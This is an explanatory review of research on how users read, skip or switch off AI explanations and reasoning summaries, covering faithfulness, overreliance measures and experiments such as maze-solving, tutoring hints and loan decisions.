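# AI explanations and their users: why people skip or switch them off, and whether design can change that

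## What an AI explanation is, and what it means to engage with one

An AI explanation, in the broad sense that researchers use, is anything a system shows the user to account for its output. For example, a spam filter may colour the words that counted against a message, and a chatbot may display some of the text it produced before replying. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of its appeal rests on the hope that users who can see the grounds for an answer are more likely to catch a wrong one. This requires users to read the explanation, and many don't.

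Someone might ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether a clause in a rental contract lets the landlord raise the rent mid-year. A "Thinking" indicator with a timer appears, followed by a collapsed section above the reply. According to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, clicking that section opens a summary of the model's thought process. The user can open it or scroll straight to the answer. On some models, the user can also switch thinking off from a menu. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, have no such switch in the app, so a user who wants less thinking can only pick a lower effort level.

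"Turning off the explanation" can therefore mean two different things. Leaving the panel closed changes only what is on the screen, while turning thinking off makes the model answer without writing out intermediate steps, which may make its answer to a hard problem worse. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes separate controls for the two, available to programmers who build on Claude. They can hide the text of the thinking, though the model still does all of it and they still pay for it, or on some models they can turn the thinking off.

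ChatGPT mixes the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that sets how much the model thinks, with settings from Instant up to Pro depending on the user's plan. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Too Much?* that the reasoning text typically sits in a drop-down that users can expand. Someone who picks Instant may just want a fast reply and have no view about explanations.

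### The forms an explanation can take

Suppose an office email filter labels a message as phishing, a fraud in which the sender poses as someone trusted. The filter could explain that label in several ways.

| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs (feature attribution) | The words "confirm your password today" in red |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier emails that the security team confirmed as fraud |
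| Written rationale | "The message demands urgent action and links to an unknown site." |
| Full reasoning trace | "The sender claims to be the bank. The link goes elsewhere. Some banks do use outside mailers, so look at the link again...", and so on for two pages |
| Reasoning summary | "Compared the link with the bank's real address and weighed the urgent tone." |

Researchers also sort explanations by format. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes one scheme that divides them into visual explanations such as heat maps, verbal explanations, and analytic explanations that use numbers and charts. But knowing how the system made an explanation helps more in judging it than knowing its format.

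*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes highlights as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most. A rough test of that claim is to delete the red words, run the filter again and see whether the label changes. A written rationale can be much less closely tied to the output. Some systems use a separate component trained on human-written explanations, which produces the sort of reason people tend to give, but nothing in its training guarantees that the reason had any part in the label.

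A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek returns this text along with the answer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* gives an example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The trace lays out two steps: getting tomorrow's date, then calling a weather tool.

Other companies show a reasoning summary, a shorter text written from the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, includes one for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary mentions the history and art of Paris and the idea of adding a hint of its charm, while the answer that follows is a single plain sentence. Google also offers summaries, which its *Gemini thinking* calls thought summaries. A different model writes the summaries for Claude, and no setting returns the raw trace. One reason companies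 show summaries instead is that raw traces may contain harmful content (OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*). The summary may leave out part of the trace, which may itself leave out part of the computation that produced the answer.

### Reading, deciding and truth

Arguments about AI explanations often conflate whether users read an explanation, whether they then make better decisions, and whether the explanation accurately describes the model. A yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two.

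The email filter marks a fraudulent invoice as safe only because its footer matches a real supplier's, which the fraudster copied. Mara, who works in accounts, has to decide whether to pay.

- The panel gives as its reason that the tone and invoice number fit earlier messages, which had no effect on the label. Mara reads every word, finds it convincing and pays.
- The panel holds the same untrue reason but takes ten seconds to load. Mara never opens it. While she waits she looks over the invoice, notices a new account number and refuses to pay.
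- The panel correctly names the footer as the reason. Mara leaves it closed and pays.

She reads in one version, decides well in another, and has a true explanation within reach in the last.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the judge assumes the explanation shows what drove the prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to provide.

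They also describe a hypothetical heat map that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the ones with coloured commas. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights never had anything to do with what drove the output. Better decisions in an experiment are therefore not, on their own, evidence that an explanation is faithful.

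Readers can't check whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who already understood how the model reached its output wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers have to test the model itself, using indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and may disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as an open problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds no agreed faithfulness metric for explanations that language models write about themselves.

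Asking for perfect faithfulness also makes little sense, because an explanation is an approximation. It loses information, and on some inputs it will not match the model's process. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. The word "reasoning" is similarly ambiguous. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) observe that some researchers use it only when a model really followed its stated steps, while others use it when the output convinces people.

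### Counting good and bad reliance

We need a count to show that someone "decides better". In another invented example, Mara handles 200 emails. The filter labels each one as safe or as phishing, and she accepts or rejects the label.

| | Mara accepts | Mara rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter right | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Filter wrong | 26 | 14 | 40 |

Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Each rate has its own denominator:

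- Overreliance rate = 26 / 40 = 65%
- Underreliance rate = 24 / 160 = 15%

Mara accepts about two-thirds of the filter's errors. These make up only 13% of all 200 emails, mostly because the filter seldom errs, so that share doesn't show how often she follows wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that is right in 75% of trials, uses the same four cells and calculates rates separately for right and wrong advice.

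Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem either. With only two possible labels, Mara is correct whenever she accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one, so she gets 136 + 14 = 150 of 200, or 75%. The filter alone gets 80%. She could match that by accepting every label, but then her overreliance rate would be 100% and she would add nothing. Her contribution shows in the gap between her acceptance rates, which are 85% when the filter is right and 65% when it is wrong. If she accepted labels at random, that gap would be about zero. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference.

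The table still doesn't show what Mara would have done without the filter. She may have accepted a wrong label because she had made the same mistake herself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, describes a newer way of counting that takes this into account. The person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI was right.

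Suppose Mara had judged the 40 mislabelled emails on her own first and got 20 of them right. She then keeps her answer on 12 of those and switches to the filter's on 8, so her relative self-reliance is 12 / 20 = 60%. On the other 20, she had made the same mistake as the filter, and she corrects 2 and leaves 18 wrong. Of the 26 errors she accepted, the filter's advice therefore changed her mind on only 8.

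Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person may rely on a system because their job requires it, even if they don't much trust it.

Calibration is how closely a user's confidence matches how often they are right. Fernandes and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of people's overall self-assessment from what they call metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident in one's right answers than in one's wrong ones. A person can have one without the other. Someone who reports 80% confidence on each of ten questions and gets eight right has judged their overall performance perfectly, but their confidence is the same for the right answers and the wrong ones. Someone who gets five of the ten right, reporting 95% confidence on those and 75% on the rest, can tell the right answers from the wrong ones but overestimates their overall performance, with an average confidence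 of 85% and a score of 50%.

### How researchers measure engagement

Engaging with an explanation means reading it and using it to judge the AI's answer. Researchers can't observe that judgment directly, so they infer it from people's behaviour, but each behavioural measure captures only part of it.

Clicks are the easiest measure of engagement to collect. A log records who opened the panel and how often, but users may not read a panel they open, and an explanation that appears by default produces no click. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, a 2024 study of software that gives learners hints, one group received the first explanation page automatically, so the researchers measured attention to that page with an eye tracker and used logs for pages that users opened themselves.

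Reading time provides further evidence of engagement, but a long pause could mean careful thought, confusion or an interruption. Decision time may reflect effort but doesn't measure performance, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Short times are also ambiguous. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020), a study of a news app, discusses how a brief visit needn't signal dissatisfaction, since some articles are short. Likewise, an expert might understand a two-line rationale at a glance. Eye tracking resolves some of this ambiguity by showing which lines a person looks at, but it needs special equipment and can't show whether they understood them.

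Other measures skip the reading and examine the decision. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt it. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) adds delegation, or how often people let the AI decide for them. For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

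A person who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. These figures measure how far people follow the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes whether they should have followed it as harder to measure. The figures also can't show whether the explanation affected the decision, since Mara might agree with the filter 81% of the time without opening a single panel.

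Error detection is the measure closest to the purpose of engagement. The researcher plants wrong answers and counts how many the user catches. A user may still catch an error from their own knowledge, without using the explanation. A user who rejects every answer will also catch every error, so researchers should report the count with the underreliance rate, which is how often users reject correct answers. Some researchers also plant faults in the explanation, such as a wrong reason for a right answer. A user who can point out the bad reason has almost certainly read it.

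Measuring can also change what people do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a 2025 paper, asks how to test people's understanding of an explanation without prompting them to study it harder. The same problem affects the answer-first procedure, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed. Designers use the same step to counter overreliance, as a form of cognitive forcing, which means making users think before they can accept the AI's answer. People in those experiments have already worked on the problem before the advice appears, but a chatbot user with a closed explanation panel and a finished answer may never do so.

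## Why a reasonable user might skip an explanation

A user who leaves an explanation panel closed may be acting reasonably, since reading takes time and often leaves the decision unchanged. Researchers disagree about why people skip explanations or gain so little from them. Some think users are sensibly saving effort, while others blame explanations that give users no way to check the answer. Others suggest psychological causes, such as snap judgement, the false sense of understanding that smooth text can give, and the wish not to know something. The remedy depends on which of these causes applies.

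### Reading as a choice about effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) borrow a cost-benefit account from behavioural economics. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. The account predicts that people will check when checking takes much less effort than doing the task and a right answer matters enough to them. They needn't weigh this up consciously. Few people, for example, send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss.

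Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task without it. In one, people estimated the calories in food from a photo, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. To check it, they had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account by having 731 online workers solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to pick the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

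In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no detectable difference on easy mazes (10 by 10 cells) but reduced overreliance on hard ones (50 by 50). The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes (25 by 25) but didn't find a clear one. The estimate for medium mazes was in the same direction as the one for hard mazes, at 0.9 on the statistical model's scale, but its 95% interval ran from −0.3 to 2.1, so a benefit remains possible.

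The form of the explanation mattered too. Another 170 people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to map onto the maze themselves. On medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn route and did no better than people who saw no explanation. This evidence is weaker than a fully randomized comparison because the researchers recruited this group later and compared it with the groups from the first experiment.

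In an exploratory follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none accepted a wrong answer. People evidently reject an answer when they can see at a glance that it's wrong. But a system that could detect the wall crossing could also have corrected its answer, so few real products could offer an explanation like this.

Overreliance also fell when people were paid more for correct answers. In an experiment on hard mazes, 114 people each did half the mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer and half for $0.50. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between full pay with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay with an explanation as well. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits, worth roughly two cents, for a drawn route than for written directions.

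The results fit the account, but they concern whether participants accepted errors, which is only indirect evidence about whether people read explanations. The route was drawn on the maze itself, where participants could hardly miss it, whereas a chatbot user has to open a panel to see an explanation. The bonus comparison also combined people who saw a route with people who didn't, so the extra money may simply have led some of them to solve the maze themselves. The explanations were also unusually good, and the puzzles had a single right answer. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos observes that developers have few explanation techniques that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand.

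Some people may also mind effort less than others. Psychologists use a scale called need for cognition to measure how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and results conflict on how it relates to the benefit of explanations. On hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on need for cognition. On medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations made less difference to high scorers. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on other tasks, in which high scorers benefited more.

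### When reading pays

An invented example shows how the costs and benefits can work out. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. A user who accepts every answer is then also right with probability a. A user who reads the explanation catches a share d of the AI's errors but wrongly rejects a share f of its right answers, so they are right with probability a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d. If a correct decision is worth V and reading costs c, reading pays when

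V[(1 − a)d − af] > c

The bracket is the share of decisions that reading rescues minus the share that it spoils. If a reader catches 40% of errors (d = 0.4) and wrongly rejects 3% of right answers (f = 0.03), the averages over 10,000 decisions are:

| AI accuracy | Errors the reader catches | Right answers the reader rejects | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 270 | +130 |
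| 95% | 200 | 285 | −85 |

At 90% accuracy, reading the explanation is worth on average 1.3% of the value of a correct decision. That is $1.30 when a correct decision is worth $100, and $0.13 when it is worth $10. If reading takes a minute and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, reading costs $0.50, so it is worthwhile for the $100 decision but not for the $10 one. The break-even value is about $38.

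At 95% accuracy the bracket is negative, so reading the explanation does harm even if it takes no time or effort. The AI makes so few errors that a 3% rate of false alarms outweighs the errors caught. With these values of d and f, the bracket reaches zero at an accuracy of d/(d + f), or about 93%.

The formula assumes that the only alternative to reading is to accept everything. It also assumes that a user who catches an error then makes the right decision, which is true when there are two options but not when the user has to find the answer among many. It counts every error the reader catches as a benefit of the explanation, though they might have noticed some of them anyway. It also leaves out whatever the user learns from one explanation that helps with later decisions.

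It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly, and dropping that assumption can reverse the result. Suppose Mara, the accounts worker with the email filter, loses $100 by paying a fraudulent invoice and $10 by holding up a genuine one. At 95% accuracy, reading the explanation now gains her about $1.70 per invoice (0.05 × 0.4 × $100 − 0.95 × 0.03 × $10), before the cost of her time.

Users can also decide answer by answer whether to read the explanation. If an invoice comes from a supplier Mara has never heard of, she may think the filter is only 60% likely to be right about it. The bracket then rises to 0.142, and a minute's reading is justified even when the decision is worth only $10. Someone who opens one panel in ten may be choosing well, if they have a good sense of which answers are doubtful.

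### Explanations that let the user check the answer

The formula takes d and f as given, but they depend heavily on what the explanation contains. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper's goal is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

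Some researchers compare the ideal explanation to the solution of a mathematical puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network, so that no two linked points match, can take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking once at each link. Similarly, when an AI draws a route on a maze, it does the searching and the user can quickly check the route.

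Few explanations let a user check an AI's answer quickly, and the format doesn't determine which ones do. Fok and Weld give two examples that both use highlighted text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so a reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In the other, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights praise near the beginning. The highlights look reassuring, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and a reader would have to read the whole review to find that out.

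Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let users verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 showed none, and in the remaining three the team did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. These past findings fit their theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public, so the table isn't an independent test.

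Many explanations instead describe the AI's process, in the hope that a user will spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can be wrong for a believable reason, so the user notices nothing, or right for a bad reason, so the user may reject a correct answer. A user who spots bad reasoning without assuming the answer is wrong still has to solve the problem from scratch. The maze has a milder version of this problem, since a route through a wall discredits the AI's argument without showing which exit is correct.

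With perfect verification (d = 1 and f = 0), the bracket in the worked example becomes 1 − a, which is never negative. Reading could then waste time but couldn't lower accuracy, and even a very poor AI could be of some use. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right and otherwise works alone, the pair's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

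On this account, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A justification the AI produced afterwards is enough if the user can check the answer with it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what a system can and can't do. Microsoft has taken up the idea in its design guidance, where *Verification-focused explanations* recommends showing evidence that helps users check an output and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

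### Snap judgement, smooth text and unwelcome information

The dual-process account starts from psychology's distinction between fast, automatic judgement (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos propose in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely analyse each AI suggestion and its explanation, but develop general rules of thumb about when to follow the AI. A user relying on such rules may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound.

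There is some evidence that an explanation can raise trust just by being there. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as genuine ones. Their own maze experiment didn't show this effect. People who got the laborious written directions accepted no more wrong answers than people who got no explanation, although they should have accepted more if the presence of an explanation was enough to raise their trust.

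Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information. People can mistake this ease for a sign that they understand the information or that it is true. A language model's polished rationale could therefore leave a user who reads it confident without helping them check anything. A polished answer could also make the rationale seem unnecessary, so that the user never opens it.

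Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, provide indirect support. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate, and these people rated the AI as more transparent. People who gave higher transparency ratings tended to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one less often. But they also tended to trust the AI's competence more and to feel more strongly that it was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with abandoning right answers more often.

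So an explanation may both help and harm the same reader. The harmful route is less certain than the experimental design might suggest, because the researchers randomised only who saw an explanation. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the tasks, so it is hard to tell what caused what. They also didn't vary how smoothly the explanations read, so the study didn't directly test fluency.

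A user may also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. For example, a loan officer who earns commission on profitable loans may see that the AI recommends rejecting an applicant. The officer may prefer not to learn that the recommendation is based on the applicant's neighbourhood, since knowing this would make it harder to follow. Chan's loan experiment looks for this kind of avoidance. Such a user understands fairly well what the explanation might show, and shortening it wouldn't make them more willing to open it.

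### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts lead to different expectations about two obvious remedies, making explanations easier to read and giving users more reason to care about the decision.

| Account | If the explanation is easier to read | If a right decision earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | More checking, fewer accepted errors | More checking, fewer accepted errors |
| Verification | Helps only if the answer also becomes easier to check | Little change where users can't check the answer |
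| Dual-process | Little change while the user follows a rule of thumb | May prompt some analysis, but habits can persist |
| Fluency | More confidence, perhaps more accepted errors | Little change, since users feel they already understand |
| Deliberate avoidance | Little change | Could mean less reading, if the explanation might get in the way of the reward |

The cost-benefit and fluency accounts differ most on ease of reading. In the mazes, easier explanations reduced overreliance, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But an error in a drawn route is visible, so whatever made the route easier to follow also made the error easier to see. Prose can be easier to read without making errors easier to see, because a well-written rationale may give the reader nothing to check.

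A task can be hard because it takes effort or because its answer is hard to verify. The maze results suggest that explanations help most on hard tasks, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the opposite with a different kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. In their study, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. About half also saw the words that had counted for and against the AI's choice. The biographies took similar effort to read, and the researchers counted one as hard if people without AI help disagreed about the answer.

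Highlights made people less likely to accept the AI's errors on easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and vanished for the hardest, where the trend suggested some harm. Zhang and colleagues think that people who were unsure of the answer had nothing to compare the AI's reasons with. The verification account would predict this result. The result contradicts a simple rule that harder tasks make explanations more useful, but not the full cost-benefit account, which requires the explanation to make checking easier. Highlighted words don't make an ambiguous biography much easier to check.

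The evidence is fairly limited because it comes from one task and 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. The interaction between explanations and difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI's errors (p = 0.039) but not for how often people chose the correct profession (p = 0.118).

The dual-process account is harder to separate from the cost-benefit one. Its supporters favour cognitive forcing, such as a delay before the AI's answer appears, to interrupt automatic acceptance. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the same measures as a way of making blind acceptance take more time or effort. Evidence that forcing reduces overreliance would therefore fit both accounts.

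### Objections to blaming the user

Fok and Weld treat lack of engagement as only one hypothesis about why explanations disappoint, and several findings suggest it isn't the whole reason. In the biography experiment, the same highlights helped on easy items but not on hard ones, and they shouldn't have helped at all if participants had ignored them. Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations can mislead even people who process them as the designers intended, in which case more reading wouldn't solve the problem.

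Users may also want a different sort of evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for proof that the tool had been clinically validated. That seems reasonable, since one good validation study could inform thousands of decisions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues likewise put the responsibility on researchers in their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They say that explanations often go unused in practice, and attribute this to a lack of established methods for fitting them into the way people work with a whole system.

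Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake on the user's part. They describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts one of the AI's rare wrong answers, the usual definition counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld call that standard outcome-graded because it depends on how things turned out. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which relying on the AI is appropriate whenever one would expect it to do better than the person. By that standard, a user who skips the explanation and accepts the answer may be acting sensibly even when the AI is wrong. But users need a fair idea of how accurate they are compared with the AI, and Fok and Weld warn that people who misjudge this may do worse.

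## Experiments in which people could read the explanation or skip it

People may leave an explanation closed because they didn't notice it, don't think it's worth the time, or prefer not to know what it contains. A click log looks the same in each case. Experiments can better distinguish these reasons, because researchers can ask people why they didn't look, put the explanation where it is hard to miss, or change what it might reveal.

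### Explanations that people have to ask for

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* reports on students who used tutoring software to learn how to solve constraint satisfaction problems, in which every variable needs a value that breaks none of the given rules. The software offered hints, and a button under each hint led to a six-page explanation of how the software had assessed the student and picked that hint. Of the 16 students who used this version, 7 (44%) opened the explanation at least once, and only 3 went past the first page.

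The researchers asked the other nine why they hadn't opened the explanation. Four saw no need for one, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. The remaining three hadn't noticed the button, so they hadn't chosen to skip the explanation.

The 44% is a rough figure because it comes from 16 people, which gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 67%. The researchers also recruited only students who scored low on need for cognition and conscientiousness, partly because earlier work had found that people low in need for cognition engaged less with these explanations. Other students might open them more often.

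Another 20 students got the first page automatically, next to the hint. An eye tracker showed that all but one looked at the page for at least five seconds the first time it appeared. Fourteen of the 20 then opened more pages, compared with 3 of the 16 who had to start by clicking the button. Some people who see no need for an explanation may not know what it offers.

But their attention didn't last. Students looked at the page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first three times it appeared, and for about 1 to 5 seconds the next three times. This may have been sensible, since parts of the text stayed the same from hint to hint. The software showed a message about the value of reading to students who closed the explanation within 27 seconds. Ten students got this message and seven dismissed it, but four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on the explanation during an earlier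 visit.

Asking for an explanation may also affect how far people follow the AI. Rebholz (2024), in *Conversational User Interfaces*, gave 472 people ten estimation tasks with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only ChatGPT's number, some also got its explanation, and others could request the explanation. People gave the advice more weight if they received an explanation or had the chance to interact with the system. Those who could request an explanation also gave the advice more weight on the trials where they did so. But they may have chosen to ask when they were already unsure of their own estimate. The result also doesn't show whether they were right to move towards ChatGPT's number.

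### Time spent on explanations already on the screen

People can ignore an explanation even when it is already on the screen and needs no click. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* began as a comparison of how different explanation formats affect trust. The plan relied on participants reading all the explanations in detail. The logged times suggested that they didn't always do this, so the researchers looked instead for what predicted the time people took. This analysis is exploratory, so it can suggest patterns but wasn't planned in advance to test them.

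The data came from 283 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and debts. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Depending on their group, people saw either no explanation or one shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or text. All three formats showed which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's suggestion.

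People took a median of 5.9 seconds to make their final choice, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. It is unclear from the paper whether the 44.8% excludes the 72 people who saw no explanation, who naturally decided faster.

In the second round of the study, the researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. That figure may overstate how often people ignored the explanations. The researchers had placed the instruction in the easiest of the 15 cases, and the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who took the test, so they had little reason to read the explanation. Anyone who read the instruction but refused to give a wrong answer would also have failed.

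Agreement with the AI was one of the clearest predictors of how long people took over their final choice. When the AI's suggestion matched their first choice, they took 54% as long as when it didn't. They took longer if they had spent longer on the first choice, perhaps because they were less sure. Experience with AI and self-rated knowledge of the subject made no detectable difference.

The time people took also depended on the explanation's format. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. This doesn't show that people considered the text more carefully, because a text takes longer to read than a few coloured cells.

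Reading less when the AI agrees is a reasonable way to save effort, and it fits the cost-benefit account. But it makes people less likely to catch mistakes they share with the AI. If Mara read explanations only when she disagreed with the email filter, she would read none for the 18 shared mistakes that she let through.

It is less clear whether reading for longer helped. People who took under two seconds over the final choice got 75.1% right, while those who took more than 20 seconds got 66.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that fast participants were still trying. But the AI was right 73% of the time, so anyone who accepted every suggestion without thinking would have done about as well as the fast participants. Harder cases may also have taken people longer.

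The switching data better show how people used the explanations. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations seem to have narrowed this gap for people with no experience of AI, who switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These subgroup figures are only descriptive, but they suggest that people may read a text for longer and be persuaded by it almost regardless of whether the AI is right.

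### What people stop looking at

Eye tracking can also show what an explanation draws attention away from. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compares AI advice on nurses' shift plans with and without explanations. With explanations, people looked more at the part of the screen that held the advice, and the median share of their gaze on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

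The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That would be a benefit if the explanations let people verify the advice. But people would also look at the plan less if they had stopped checking the advice.

This shift of attention can do harm when the AI highlights the wrong place. In a factory inspection task reported in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), 30 people looked for faults in moulds with help from an AI. In one condition, the AI also highlighted the suspected fault. When the highlight was in the wrong place, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without highlights. They looked at the real fault in 53.6% of the trials with a misplaced highlight, less often than without highlights.

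When the AI raised a false alarm, people also searched for less time with highlights (2.1 seconds) than without them (3.9 seconds). The highlights may have saved effort there, since there was no fault to find and people could check the marked spot and move on. Checking only the marked spot is risky when the fault is somewhere else. Most participants still made justified decisions in most trials, but an explanation that holds people's attention can lead them to skip the evidence they need to judge the answer.

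### Choosing not to know

The studies so far gave people no obvious motive to avoid an explanation, but an experiment by Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, gave them one. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that issued real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed applicants. An AI had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk.

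Chan (2025) preregistered the design in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, planning to recruit 2,500 people from Prolific. Participants could approve one or both loans, and their answers would decide the real outcome if a random draw selected them. Half would receive a bonus unrelated to repayment, while the other half would have a stake in whether the loans were repaid. According to a third-party summary, Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, the bonus was a fixed $0.50 for the first group and $1.00, depending on repayment, for the second.

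Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the high-risk rating before they decided. The most detailed version showed how much each fact about the applicant, including race and gender, had contributed to the rating. When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. Altiorem puts the shift towards treating the applicants equally at 7.4 percentage points. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment therefore had a financial reason to skip the explanation.

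*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a December 2025 version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. These figures may not describe the same people, since the registered plan gave only about a quarter of participants a choice about the scores.

Comparing the two kinds of bonus is more informative. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those with the neutral bonus to ask for the risk scores, and less likely to ask for the explanations. In one condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. Altiorem reports a figure of 8.8 points, which apparently isn't limited to that condition.

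Chan's design could also test whether the gap between the two bonus groups arose just because participants with money at stake thought race and gender wouldn't help them predict repayment. For some participants, Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even. This is no more useful for predicting repayment, but learning that the AI had used it wouldn't raise any question of discrimination. With this change, the gap almost vanished. It also faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. Both results support his interpretation that people were avoiding what they might learn about discrimination.

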